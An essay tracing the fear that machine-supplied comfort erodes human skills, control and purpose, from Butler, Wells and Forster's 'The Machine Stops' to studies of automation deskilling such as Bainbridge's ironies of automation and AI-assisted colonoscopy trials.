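# Machines, Comfort and the Loss of Human Agency and Meaning: From Forster and Toffler to Present Debates

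## The fear and its three claims

Since the nineteenth century, novelists, futurists and, more recently, AI researchers have worried that comfort might harm people. In their accounts, machines become good enough to supply food, transport, amusement and eventually decisions. People who no longer need to do these things for themselves lose the ability to do them, their say over how they live, and the feeling that their lives are worthwhile. A famous early version is E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live underground in the care of one vast Machine. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) brought a related worry about human control into popular forecasting. Since 2025, AI researchers have debated "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them.

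In most versions of this fear, the machines do roughly what their makers built them to do, and people willingly accept each new one because it makes life easier. Unlike in films about robot revolts, no machine attacks anyone. This makes the fear hard to judge, because there may be no moment of disaster to point to and the people affected may be perfectly content.

### Handing things over

Agency is the ability to make one's own choices and have them affect what happens. A prisoner who is free only to choose what to think about lacks agency in this sense, and so does a sleepwalker, who can affect things without choosing to. Meaning, or purpose, is the sense that what one does matters and is worth the effort. An automated system is any machine or program that does work or makes decisions in place of people, such as a dishwasher, an autopilot or a chatbot.

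Delegation means handing a task or decision to a machine or another person with the option of taking it back. Dependence means being unable to do without a system, or able to do so only with great difficulty. Handing over a task may look the same in both cases, but they differ in how hard it is to go back. Going back can become harder without anyone intending it. The person may forget how to do the task, or the older way of doing it may vanish, as when the last shop in town stops selling maps. Other people may also come to expect the speed that only the machine allows.

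Dependence does not necessarily reduce agency. A person who depends completely on a pacemaker can do far more with it than without it. A writer who claims that a dependence is harmful has to show what the dependent person has lost.

### Abilities, control, purpose

The fear usually arrives as a single picture of helpless people in comfortable rooms, but it contains three separate claims:

- People lose abilities. They stop practising things that machines do for them and become worse at them, which researchers call skill loss or deskilling. When skill loss spreads across a whole society, until people could no longer run their civilisation without machines, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's word for it is enfeeblement.
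- People lose control. Decisions that shape their lives pass to automated systems, or to whoever owns the systems, and their own choices stop making much difference.
- People lose purpose. Nothing they do seems needed any longer, and they cease to find it worth doing.

A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years may not be able to find her way across her own city without it. She still picks the destination, though, and can ignore the device whenever she likes. The trip also still has a point, because she was going to see her sister and was never interested in the route. So the claim about abilities holds for her, but the other two do not.

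Small changes to the example show other ways in which one claim can be true without another. A delivery driver may know every street in the district but have to follow the route on his employer's screen, so he has kept the ability and lost control. A taxi driver who spent years learning the city may find that any newcomer with a phone can now do the job. She still has her knowledge and is free to use it, but she may have lost the reason for having it.

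The losses these claims describe can also reinforce one another. A driver who no longer knows the city cannot easily tell when the device has chosen a bad route, so her right to overrule it is less useful. A taxi driver who sees no point in her knowledge will stop keeping it up. The strongest versions of the fear rely on links like these, in which lost skill leads to lost control and both lead to a life without purpose. Each link is plausible but needs its own evidence, because showing that drivers forget routes does not show that they are losing control of their lives.

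The three claims also call for different kinds of evidence. Ability is the easiest to test, because researchers can take the machine away and see how people perform. Control is harder to test, because researchers have to find out who can overrule a system, whether anyone does, and what happens when they do. To study purpose, researchers mostly have to ask people how they feel, and people who have adjusted to a narrow life may say they are happy.

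### Two forerunners: Butler and Wells

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published the letter *Darwin among the Machines* in the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". He applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machines. Butler treated them as a new kingdom of life that had developed from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He argued that usefulness to people played the role for machines that natural selection plays for animals and plants. Since machines were improving far faster than anything alive, he concluded that people were building their own successors.

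Butler expected humanity's machine successors to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, mend them and build new ones. People would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and on the whole they would be better off tame than wild. He thought this servitude had already begun, since more men every day were spending their working lives tending machinery. He closed by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that any objection that this was impossible would prove the servitude had started.

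It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. He describes a pocket watch as a little animal and looks forward, with a straight face, to the marriage of two steam engines. Taken as an argument, however, the letter is almost entirely about lost control. His tame humans keep their skills, because the machines need competent people to look after them. They have plenty of work, and he allows that they may even improve. The argument's weak point is that the machines' dependence on people, which Butler gives as the reason they will be kind, also gives people power over them. Stokers can stop an engine that needs them, so the machines can rule only if the stokers never stop work together. Butler half concedes this when he writes that machines will rely on people for the survival of their kind until they can reproduce unaided.

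Butler recalled in a later preface to *Erewhon* (1872) that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. He extended its argument in *The Book of the Machines*, a chapter in which the narrator translates a treatise by a writer from the imaginary country he is visiting. The treatise opens with the early earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust. The writer reasons that nobody looking at it then would have predicted consciousness, so the fact that machines have little consciousness now doesn't mean they won't have more later. He fears how quickly machines are turning into something else, rather than any machine that exists, and he sees no comparable gain coming in human powers. He therefore wants to destroy the more advanced machines at once, while people still can, though he admits they are harmless.

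This argument depends on the assumption that the trend will continue, for which the writer offers little evidence beyond the record so far. It also moves away from comfort, because the danger it describes lies in what machines may become, whatever habits people form in the meantime.

H. G. Wells put comfort at the centre in *The Time Machine* (1895). His Time Traveller arrives in the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small, pretty, gentle people who live among decaying palaces, do no work, and lose interest in a stranger within minutes. They have forgotten how to make fire. The Traveller's first explanation is that civilisation succeeded too well. He reasons that "strength is the outcome of need; security sets a premium on feebleness." Hardship had made people strong, brave and clever, because those who were not did not survive. Once medicine, farming and social peace had removed the hardship,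 these qualities were useless and even a burden, since energetic people grew restless with nothing to do. Over many generations the qualities faded.

He later finds that this is at best half the truth. A second human species, the Morlocks, lives underground among the machinery. He supposes that the split began as an ordinary class difference, with the Eloi descending from the owners of the industrial age and the Morlocks from its workers. By the time he arrives, the Morlocks are eating the Eloi, whom he compares to cattle because they know of no enemies and provide for no needs.

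Wells explains more fully than Butler how the loss happens. In his version people lose abilities first and then control, because those who cannot mend a machine or strike a match are at the mercy of those who can. But he describes a biological process that takes hundreds of thousands of years, so even if his account is sound, it cannot bear on anyone now living. The process that matters for present debates is skill loss through lack of practice, which would act within one lifetime.

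The Morlocks also show that the Eloi's ease has always depended on other people's labour, a point that later versions of the story often drop. It therefore makes little sense to ask what comfort does to "humanity" without asking whose comfort it is.

### Hopes with fears attached

Butler and Wells both start with something people want and show how it turns bad. Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal found that stories about intelligent machines usually follow this pattern. Their paper *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identifies four hopes, each paired with a fear.

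People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity along the way and ending up more machine than human. They hope that machines will fulfil every desire but fear that people will then have no use for one another. They hope for power over others but fear that the machines will turn on their owners. The pair closest to this report's subject is ease and obsolescence, the hope for a life free of work and the fear of becoming redundant.

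Cave and Dihal treat loss of control as what turns each hope into its paired fear, rather than as one fear among several. In the case of ease, people who do no work have leisure if they decide what the machines do, and for whom, but are redundant if someone else decides. Skill loss has no pair of its own in this scheme, and lost purpose comes in mainly through obsolescence.

The public knows these stories too. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reported an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population, who judged a one-sentence version of each hope and fear. Respondents most often recognised obsolescence (55%), followed by ease (53%). Ease was one of only two items that excited more people than they worried. Obsolescence worried 51% and excited 8%, and no other item drew more concern. Nearly 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops.

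The 51% figure for obsolescence measures unease about several things, of which lost skill is one. The sentence that respondents read combined over-reliance on machines with the replacement of people in jobs, relationships and socialising. Cave and colleagues say they meant it to refer mainly to work but mistakenly merged it with the item on preferring machines to people. The survey also predates the chatbots that millions of people now use.

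### What would make it a risk

A fear that half the population recognises can still be only a theme, a pattern that writers enjoy and readers find familiar. Cave and Dihal argue that such perceptions can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate a technology, even when they have little to do with the real technology. But calling the fear a risk to society makes a claim about the world, and that claim should pass four tests.

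The argument needs **a stated mechanism**, the steps that lead from using the machine to suffering the loss, in enough detail that a critic could show one of them to be false. This matters more here than for most dangers because there may be no culprit, which would leave only the steps to examine. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes enfeeblement as a "systemic" risk, one that comes from the way AI fits into society as a whole and does not require any single system to misbehave.

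**Evidence that the mechanism operates.** A story can show how a loss might happen, but neither stories nor surveys of worried people can show that it does. Expert opinion has the same limit. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which they could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The specialists gave each risk more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But Saeri and colleagues note that the averages summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. To show that the loss happens, researchers would need to measure it in people who use automated systems and compare them with similar people who do not.

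**Large scale.** Scale depends on how many people a loss affects and how much it harms each of them. Satellite navigation may have weakened the sense of direction of tens of millions of drivers, but few of them would call it a misfortune. The usual measures of catastrophe don't suit this fear well. Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They also allow for intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Loss of control or purpose would have to count as this kind of harm, which is much harder to measure. Grey and Segerie describe an extreme case they call "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for a reason to live, in which everyone is safe and well supplied but nobody can find anything worth doing.

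**Difficulty of reversal.** Grey and Segerie reserve the word "existential" for harms from which humanity could never recover its full potential. They rank even the death of a tenth of the world's population below that if recovery remains possible. Smaller losses also vary in how hard they are to reverse. A driver who has forgotten the city can probably relearn it within weeks, because other people still know it and maps still exist. A society in which nobody knows the city or remembers how to make a map would need much longer. Whether a society can reverse the loss therefore determines whether it is delegating to machines or dependent on them. Butler applied this test in 1863, when he took the impossibility of destroying the machines as proof that people were no longer their masters.

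## Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909)

Butler had asked whether people could still destroy their machines if they chose to, and Forster's (1909) short story *The Machine Stops* describes people who could not survive without theirs. It appeared in the Oxford and Cambridge Review in November 1909. Writers on technology still cite it, partly because it contains video calls and online lectures and partly because it sets out in some detail how a comfortable society might die.

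### Vashti and Kuno

In a distant future, people live underground, each alone in an identical six-sided room. Buttons bring food, clothing, music, a hot bath or a bed. Vashti, a toothless and hairless woman of about five feet, knows several thousand people but rarely meets one. She spends her days swapping "ideas" with them and giving ten-minute lectures on the history of Australian music, which her audience watch from their own armchairs. The only book in her room is the Book of the Machine, a manual that tells her which button to press for any need, and she kisses it when she feels sure that nobody is looking.

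Her son Kuno lives on the other side of the world. He calls and asks her to visit because he wants to see her "not through the Machine". She thinks he looks sad but can't be sure, since the picture does not show subtle expressions. She puts him off at first, then makes the two-day journey by air-ship and hates it. When an attendant puts out a hand to steady her, Vashti is outraged, because people no longer touch. She asks the attendant to cover the window when the Himalayas come into view, and later closes the blind herself over Greece, because the views give her no ideas.

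Kuno has news that he would not tell Vashti over the Machine. The authorities have threatened him with Homelessness, which means expulsion to the surface, where the air is supposed to kill, because he went outside without a permit. He had paced the railway platform until he was tired, which gave him back a sense of near and far. Then he exercised until he could hold a pillow at arm's length for several minutes, climbed an old ventilation shaft and came out in a grassy hollow in Wessex. The Mending Apparatus, a mass of long white worms that repair damage to the Machine, followed him up the shaft and dragged him back. He says that a woman living on the surface ran to help him and that one of the worms killed her. Vashti decides that he is mad and goes home.

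Years later Kuno calls Vashti again to tell her that the Machine is stopping, and she laughs. Small faults appear, then serious ones, and at last the light and air fail. Mother and son find each other in the dark among the dying, and he kisses her just before a crashing air-ship breaks the city open.

### From comfort to collapse

Forster's narrator blames the disaster on humanity's "desire for comfort". Forster scatters the steps from that desire to the disaster through the story, but put in order they form a causal explanation that a critic can examine.

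The loss of agency begins with a change in the use of transport. The previous civilisation used its tunnels and air-ships to take people to things, but Vashti's uses them to bring things to people. Once every place has the same rooms and the same food, nobody has a reason to go anywhere. Each improvement that saves people some effort also gives them fewer occasions to make any.

People who seldom experience the world directly come to fear it, and eventually to look down on it. A celebrated lecturer warns, "Beware of first-hand ideas!" and recommends learning about the French Revolution through a chain of ten intermediaries. When the Central Committee abolishes respirators, the masks that people need on the surface, a few lecturers complain that they can no longer reach their subject. They soon find that a lecture on the sea is just as well received when they compile it from earlier lectures.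 After that, nobody underground can independently check what they are told.

Meanwhile, knowledge of the Machine becomes divided. People still work on it, but with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". The better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. The designers left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion. This division makes life in the Machine deadly rather than merely dull, yet Forster gives it a single paragraph, which is too weak to explain the collapse. Divided knowledge becomes fatal only when nobody can put the parts back together. Nobody understands the whole of a modern city's food supply either, but people still eat because specialists can find one another when something breaks.

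Vashti's contemporaries begin to worship the Machine openly, though they avoid the word "religion", and each prays to a favourite part of it, such as the lifts or the optic plates. Worship changes how they respond to faults. Vashti tells a friend that Kuno's warning would be impious if it were not mad. When the beds fail, a celebrated lecturer asks for patience because the Mending Apparatus "has treated us so well in the past".

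People also get used to the Machine's faults. When gasping noises spoil Vashti's music, she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. It tells her that the Central Committee accepts no personal complaints and that it will forward hers in turn, but refuses to say whether anyone else has complained. Before long she hears the gasps as part of the melody, and her friends accept mouldy fruit and stinking bath water in the same way. Forster had to invent less for this step than for any of the others. Each person knows about only a few faults, each fault is bearable, and the one office that could add them up does not share the total.

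Then one day the beds do not appear anywhere in the world. The Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus is "itself in need of repair". Somebody proposes that the inhabitants of Sumatra learn to work the central power station, which is in France. When the communication system fails, the silence alone kills thousands of people who have heard the Machine's hum since birth.

The collapse depends on Forster's undefended assumption that the whole world runs on one Machine with no fallback. Jonsson (2012), in *Man is the Measure*, reads the ending as a failure of adaptation. In her account, the underground people die because they adapted to one narrow and unreliable niche and could not move outside it when conditions changed, not because they adapted to machines. If she is right, a society with several independent systems, or with a minority who kept up the old skills, might be just as comfortable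 and survive. Finding out whether real people lose skills when machines take over requires experiments, not just the story.

### An answer to Wells

In a preface to his collected stories, Forster called this one "a counterblast to one of the heavens of H.G.Wells", as quoted in the entry on *The Machine Stops* in NYU's medical humanities database. Scholars usually take the heaven to be *A Modern Utopia* (1905), where Wells described a World State in which machines do most of the drudgery and a disciplined order of volunteers, the samurai, governs. Forster kept the world government and the freedom from toil but replaced the capable governors with a committee that announces changes it did not cause.

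Literary Hub's *How E.M. Forster's Only Foray Into Sci-Fi Predicted Social Distancing* adds a prompt besides Wells, the flights of the aviator Henri Farman, which Forster took as proof that machines could do anything. Seegert (2010), in *Technology and the Fleshly Interface in Forster's "The Machine Stops"*, identifies aestheticism as a target of the story, alongside the technological optimism of Wells and the American utopian Edward Bellamy. Followers of aestheticism wanted to experience the world wholly through art. This second target helps to explain why Vashti is so busy. She lectures, keeps up with her correspondents and never has time for anything, and her busyness is part of what Forster is mocking.

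Forster's counterblast is a little unfair to Wells. Wells had himself described a helpless, machine-fed people in *The Time Machine*, and to guard against that danger he required the samurai of his utopia to keep fit and spend a week of every year alone in wild country. But Forster's story suggests that such rules can fail, since the Machine's designers also left good directions, and their successors followed them with less and less understanding.

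Jonsson asks whether Forster has also been unfair to the society he invented. It has ended hunger, thirst and war, its members are materially equal, and they spend their days on culture and conversation. She thinks some readers would enjoy Vashti's life as described. She argues that Forster turns readers against it long before anything breaks through the way he tells the story, with cold colours, a windowless cell and a main character who dislikes the stars.

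Her point separates two complaints that the ending combines. One is that life inside the Machine is fragile, and the other is that it would be a poor life even if the Machine ran forever. Better engineering would address only the first. Forster offers some evidence for the second. Vashti believes that she is growing more spiritual, yet after an unsuccessful lecture she sometimes asks for Euthanasia, which the Machine refuses her because deaths may not outnumber births. She feels that there is something special about each of her children, although the Book teaches that a parent's duties end at birth. Jonsson describes her as having rebellious impulses that she cannot connect to the way she lives.

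### The sin against the body

In Forster's view, life in the Machine is poor mainly because of what it does to the body. As Vashti and Kuno die, they weep for humanity, and chiefly for "the sin against the body", the narrator's phrase for centuries of neglect of the muscles, the nerves and the five senses. People had excused this neglect with "talk of evolution", as if it were progress. Kuno's motto is "Man is the measure", and he calls a place near only if he can get there quickly on foot, however fast the train is. People who stop walking therefore lose part of their understanding as well as an ability, because distance no longer means anything to them.

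The narrator then compares civilisation to a garment that was heavenly as long as man "could shed it at will" but has ended by strangling him. He approves of people delegating work to machines only as long as they can still do without them.

Seegert finds this image the weakest thing in the story. It presupposes a natural body underneath the clothes, and he argues that no such body has ever existed, because humans evolved together with their tools, replaced fur with clothing, and needed technology to survive long before any Machine. He adds that Kuno's contact with nature is less direct than Kuno believes. Kuno prepares for his escape by attending a lecture on Wessex, and once there he sees the hills through stories of King Alfred and the Danes. Seegert also asks whether a foot must be bare to touch the ground more truly than a tyre does. He considers moccasins, sandals, hiking boots and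 artificial limbs, finds no place to draw the line, and concludes that what feels direct is a matter of habit.

This refutes the narrator's idea of "beautiful naked man", but it is a weaker objection to the test of whether people could take the garment off. Nobody can give up clothing and cooking altogether, so some dependence is part of being human. But a cook whose stove breaks can light a fire, borrow a neighbour's stove or call someone to repair it. Vashti can only press more buttons, because the Machine supplies everything and nobody can repair it.

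Brincker (2026), in *Thinking Through the Dream of Automation*, offers an explanation of the harm that does not require a naked body. She traces it to the loss of the conditions that let people fit second-hand experience into a coherent picture of the world, rather than to automation or mediation as such. These conditions concern time, finding one's way and other people, and Vashti lacks all of them. She has no day or night, every place she could travel to looks the same, and her thousands of acquaintances know the world only through plates like hers.

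Other scholars start from sex and power. Jonsson notes that critics have examined Forster's suppressed homosexuality, and the title of Pordzik's *Closet Fantasies and the Future of Desire* (2010) suggests a similar focus. The story has material for such readings, since the authorities send one man to Sumatra to breed and refuse Kuno's request to become a father. Mitrulescu (2026), in *Against the Machine*, offers an ecofeminist reading in which the Machine stands for a logic of domination that justifies exploiting both women and nature. The narrator's remark that humanity had "exploited the riches of nature too far" supports the claim about nature. The plot gives less support to the claim about women, because the Machine treats men and women much the same.

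### Did they surrender willingly?

Readers often take the story as a warning about consent. An essay on AI and freedom by the Cosmos Institute's founder, also titled *The Machine Stops*, describes Vashti as a woman who "willingly surrenders" to the Machine's control. It connects her with Alexis de Tocqueville's nineteenth-century fear of a central power that offers safety and convenience while it wears away people's independence.

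Much of the text supports this. Vashti loves her room. Until respirators are banned, she can legally visit the surface with a permit, but she thinks the idea vulgar. People accept the ban quietly. The narrator says that the Central Committee no more caused these changes than kings caused the wars of their time, and that it yielded to "some invincible pressure" whose origin nobody knew.

But Forster also put a good deal of force into this society, and readers who stress consent tend to leave it out:

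- Officials examine every infant at birth and destroy those who promise to be unusually strong.
- The Committee decides who may have children, and Kuno is not a type worth handing on.
- Those who reject the minimum creed, "undenominational Mechanism", live in danger of Homelessness. An earlier committee had made the same penalty apply to pilots who raced the sun around the globe.
- After an event called the Great Rebellion, the authorities left the bones of the people they had expelled lying around the exits as a lesson.

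Seegert treats the ban on respirators and the new religion as measures against rebels like Kuno. Both do follow his escape, but the narrator attributes them to tendencies already present in people's minds, so Seegert's explanation goes beyond the text. The Great Rebellion is clearer evidence of resistance, because many people once refused this life and rebelled, and the authorities expelled them to what everyone believed was certain death.

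That history changes the meaning of Vashti's contentment. Few people in her time need forcing, because force has already shaped who gets born and what the living can imagine. When Kuno tells her that he found "a way of my own" to the surface, she doesn't understand the phrase until he repeats it. In *When the Machine Stops*, March-Russel reads the story as a comment on people's shrinking capacity to picture and share a different reality. If he is right, Vashti can't picture an alternative, so her contentment is poor evidence that she chose her life.

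Forster's people are feeble partly because they never exercise and partly because their rulers have killed the strong for generations. The second cause also weakens the story as a demonstration of what comfort does. Kuno, who escaped the killing, exercises in his room day after day until he is strong enough to climb a shaft. His case suggests that muscles weakened only by disuse could recover. Anyone who cites the story against smartphones or chatbots is relying on only the first cause.

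### The missing beginning and the survivors

The Cosmos Institute essay points out that the story starts in the middle. Forster never explains why people went underground, how the Machine came to power, what made the air deadly or what the rebels wanted, though he gives hints about the past. Earlier generations felled the Himalayan forests to make newspaper. The workmen who built the city went home each evening to the starlight. After the racing pilots failed to outrun the sun, science "retreated into the ground" to work on problems it was certain of solving. The gap is awkward for a warning, because the period when people went from delegating to the Machine to depending on it, and could still have turned back, is over before the story begins.

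The story also leaves uncertain whether anyone survives on the surface. The people underground believe that it supports no higher life. Kuno reports one woman there and her death, and says his mother will never know part of his tale. But as he dies, he claims to have seen the surface people, "spoken to them, loved them". Forster offers no other witness. If Kuno is telling the truth, the belief that kept everyone below was false. He also calls the survivors "the Homeless", which implies that some of those thrown out to die had learned to live outside. Seegert suggests that the outer air was never short of oxygen, and that lungs used to processed air had lost the ability to breathe it.

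Humanity also survives the catastrophe, so although billions may die (Forster gives no number), the disaster need not be existential by the definition that Grey and Segerie use. Vashti expects that "some fool will start the Machine again". Kuno answers that humanity has learnt its lesson, but he gives no reason to think so, and the people who have just learnt it are dying.

### The story in the age of AI

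Each generation of readers has seen its own technology in the story. Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* records that critics have called it a prophecy of the internet, globalisation and pandemic lockdowns, and that Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, referred to it in a lecture on AI and the future of literature.

The story's treatment of second-hand ideas applies most directly to AI. The law professor Daniel Solove, in *A Century Ago, E.M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" Predicted How AI...*, compares the lecturer's chain of ten intermediaries with search engines that give users an AI summary in place of links. He finds the same readiness to accept the "good enough" that Vashti shows when she can't read her son's face. He also objects that summaries take readers away from the writers whose work they draw on, and quotes a newspaper columnist's estimate that publishers lost about a quarter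 of their traffic when Google gave outside links less prominence. The story's lectures on the sea, made out of other lectures, are a close parallel that Solove does not mention, since there too the supply of first-hand reports dries up and the audience notices no difference.

The comparison is limited because Solove's readers can still open the original page, whereas Vashti's contemporaries no longer have the respirators they would need to visit the surface. Solove also retells the story as if the surface really were unlivable, a belief that Kuno's journey puts in doubt.

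The Cosmos Institute essay applies the story to two things its author thinks are making people passive. The first is recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online, which he estimates now mediate about a fifth of waking life. The second is top-down regulation of AI in the name of safety or justice. The story fits this second worry less well, because Forster's Central Committee reacts to events, and its worst failing in the final crisis is that it cannot get anything repaired. A reader could as easily use the story to argue for stronger public oversight of systems everyone depends on.

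Brincker compares 1909 with the present more carefully. She examines addictive design and personalisation based on users' data, and says that present automation differs from Forster's vision, even though it may threaten people's thinking and social life in fairly predictable ways. Personalisation is the clearest difference. Everyone underground has the same bed, the same Book and the same room, and Vashti can't have the smaller bed she wants because that would mean altering the Machine. A present-day recommender system would detect her preference and adapt to it.

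The Machine is also less like AI than the story's admirers suggest. It makes music and rhymes, but nobody asks it for advice, and Forster never shows it reasoning. It more closely resembles a utility network. AI might most change the step in Forster's chain of events that he treated most briefly, the loss of anyone who understands the whole. A program able to trace a fault through every part of a complicated system could restore some of the understanding that Forster's specialists had lost. It could also leave people dependent on something nobody knows how to repair, as Vashti was with the Mending Apparatus.

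## Do people lose skills when machines take over?

Forster's underground people died because nobody could repair the Machine any more. Comfort could bring real people to that point only if they lost abilities. In recent years researchers have tested whether this happens to doctors, schoolchildren, programmers and paid volunteers. Some did worse than people who had never had the machine, and some did better, partly because the studies measured different things.

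If a nurse works out drug doses with a calculator and it breaks one day, she may make more mistakes than she used to. She does worse without the tool, but perhaps only because she is rusty or flustered by the breakdown. A trainee who has had the calculator since her first day may never have learnt the sums, which is a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill. The nurse would have suffered a lasting loss if she went back to pencil and paper for a month and still made more mistakes than she did before the calculator arrived.

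A single test on the day the calculator breaks cannot show whether people have lost a skill for good, are out of practice, or never learned it. To show a lasting loss, researchers have to know how well people did before they had the machine, test them without it, and test them again after they have had time to practise. A failure to learn could matter as much to a society as a lasting loss, because it leaves fewer people who can teach the skill.

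### The operator who only watches

The best-known explanation of how automation weakens skill is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She noticed that designers automate a plant because they think its human operators are unreliable, then rely on those same operators for every task the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice the operators watch the machine and take over when it fails.

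Taking over from an automatic system is hard, partly because the operator has to control the process by hand, and Bainbridge writes that "physical skills deteriorate when they are not used". An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Someone who has watched a screen for years may have become a novice again, and he can't easily tell whether the plant is misbehaving because of the fault or his own clumsy corrections. He also has to work out what has gone wrong. People gain the knowledge this takes by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall it quickly only if they use it often. The operator also starts without a picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the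 process.

If the operator has to step in, something unusual is probably wrong, so he needs more skill than average at a time when he has less. The automatic controls may even have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it was too big to control.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, he cannot properly check those decisions.

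Bainbridge saw that the damage might take a generation to appear. The people watching the automated plants of her day had once run plants by hand, though they would become rusty. She reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would never have learnt.

Her paper is mainly an argument. It cites research on the difference between novices and experienced operators and on the limits of attention, but it gives no measurements of operators before and after automation. She does not blame the operators for wanting an easy life. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Those operators wanted to keep working by hand and their employer stopped them, so people can lose practice without choosing comfort.

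Bainbridge suggests that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if managers find that idea laughable, practise on a simulator. Where stopping the process is cheap and simple, she recommends that the machine shut it down automatically. Nobody can program a simulator with unforeseen faults, so operators also need to learn general problem-solving. She adds that the most successful automated systems, which need people least often, may need the most spending on training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to her argument to criticise specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It argues that they tend to treat differences in how people perform as a liability, though few of their own solutions would work without people's ability to adapt.

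### When dependence is still safer

An employer might accept the loss of skill anyway, as an invented example shows. Suppose that experts working without a machine make errors in 10 of every 1,000 cases. A machine then takes over and fails in 1 case per 1,000, and the staff's only job is to catch its failures. Practised staff miss 5% of these, so 0.05 errors per 1,000 cases get through. Unpractised staff miss 40%, so 0.4 get through, which is eight times as many but still far fewer than the 10 made without the machine.

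| Arrangement | Errors per 1,000 cases, machine available | Errors per 1,000 cases, long outage |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with no machine | 10 | 10 |
| Machine with practised staff | 0.05 | 10 |
| Machine with unpractised staff | 0.4 | 50 |

An automated workplace is eight times more dangerous when its workers have lost practice, but it is still 25 times safer than it was before automation. If we considered only ordinary days, keeping people in practice would seem hardly worth the trouble.

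During a long outage, unpractised staff err in 50 of every 1,000 cases, 40 more than the old experts would have. When the machine is working, it prevents 9.6 errors per 1,000 cases, so it takes about 4,200 ordinary cases to make up for an outage of 1,000. Relying on the machine leads to more errors overall than having no machine only if outages cover nearly a fifth of all cases.

Unpractised staff compare much less well with practised staff. If outages cover one case in a hundred, unpractised staff make about 0.9 errors per 1,000 cases overall, more than half of them during outages, while practised staff make about 0.15. An employer who wants the lower figure has to pay for practice, and staff who practise on real cases without the machine's help make 10 errors per 1,000 on those cases. Leaving outages aside, this practice causes more errors than it prevents once it takes up more than about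 3.5% of cases, or 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. This is a good reason to use Bainbridge's simulators, where mistakes hurt nobody.

The example also treats every error as equally bad, no matter when it happens. In a real outage, every workplace that uses the same machine might lose it on the same day, so none could borrow staff from another. Forster's story is the extreme case, since everyone in it depends on a single Machine.

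### Experts who lose their machine

The gap between practised and unpractised staff in the example is an assumption. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the study people most often cite as evidence that such a gap exists. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer.

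In late 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a larger trial, they used it on some days and switched it off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the system arrived (795 patients) with those they did without it in the three months after (648 patients). The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience.

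Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though its size is uncertain. It persisted when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the rate fell at all four centres. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the result had surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on the AI (Rogelberg, 2025).

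The study has no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers also have no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they can't check whether busier doctors hurried. They acknowledge both problems and note that the rate fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

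Budzyń and colleagues also found that the doctors' detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% they had managed unaided before it arrived. They suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened from using it. But something else about that winter, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload, could have lowered detection with or without the AI. The difference may also be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after adjustment. When working unaided, the doctors found no fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, after the AI arrived than before, although these were rare in both periods.

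Another study found no such decline. Okumura and colleagues assessed 53 endoscopists over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies at a single centre, which had AI in half of its examination rooms. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% kept improving in examinations without AI, and those who started lower showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, called this "a reassuring signal". The study wasn't randomised either, and one centre may not be typical. Still, it lasted much longer than the Polish one, and its strongest doctors improved, whereas the strongest Polish centres got worse. That makes regression to the mean a more plausible explanation for part of the Polish drop.

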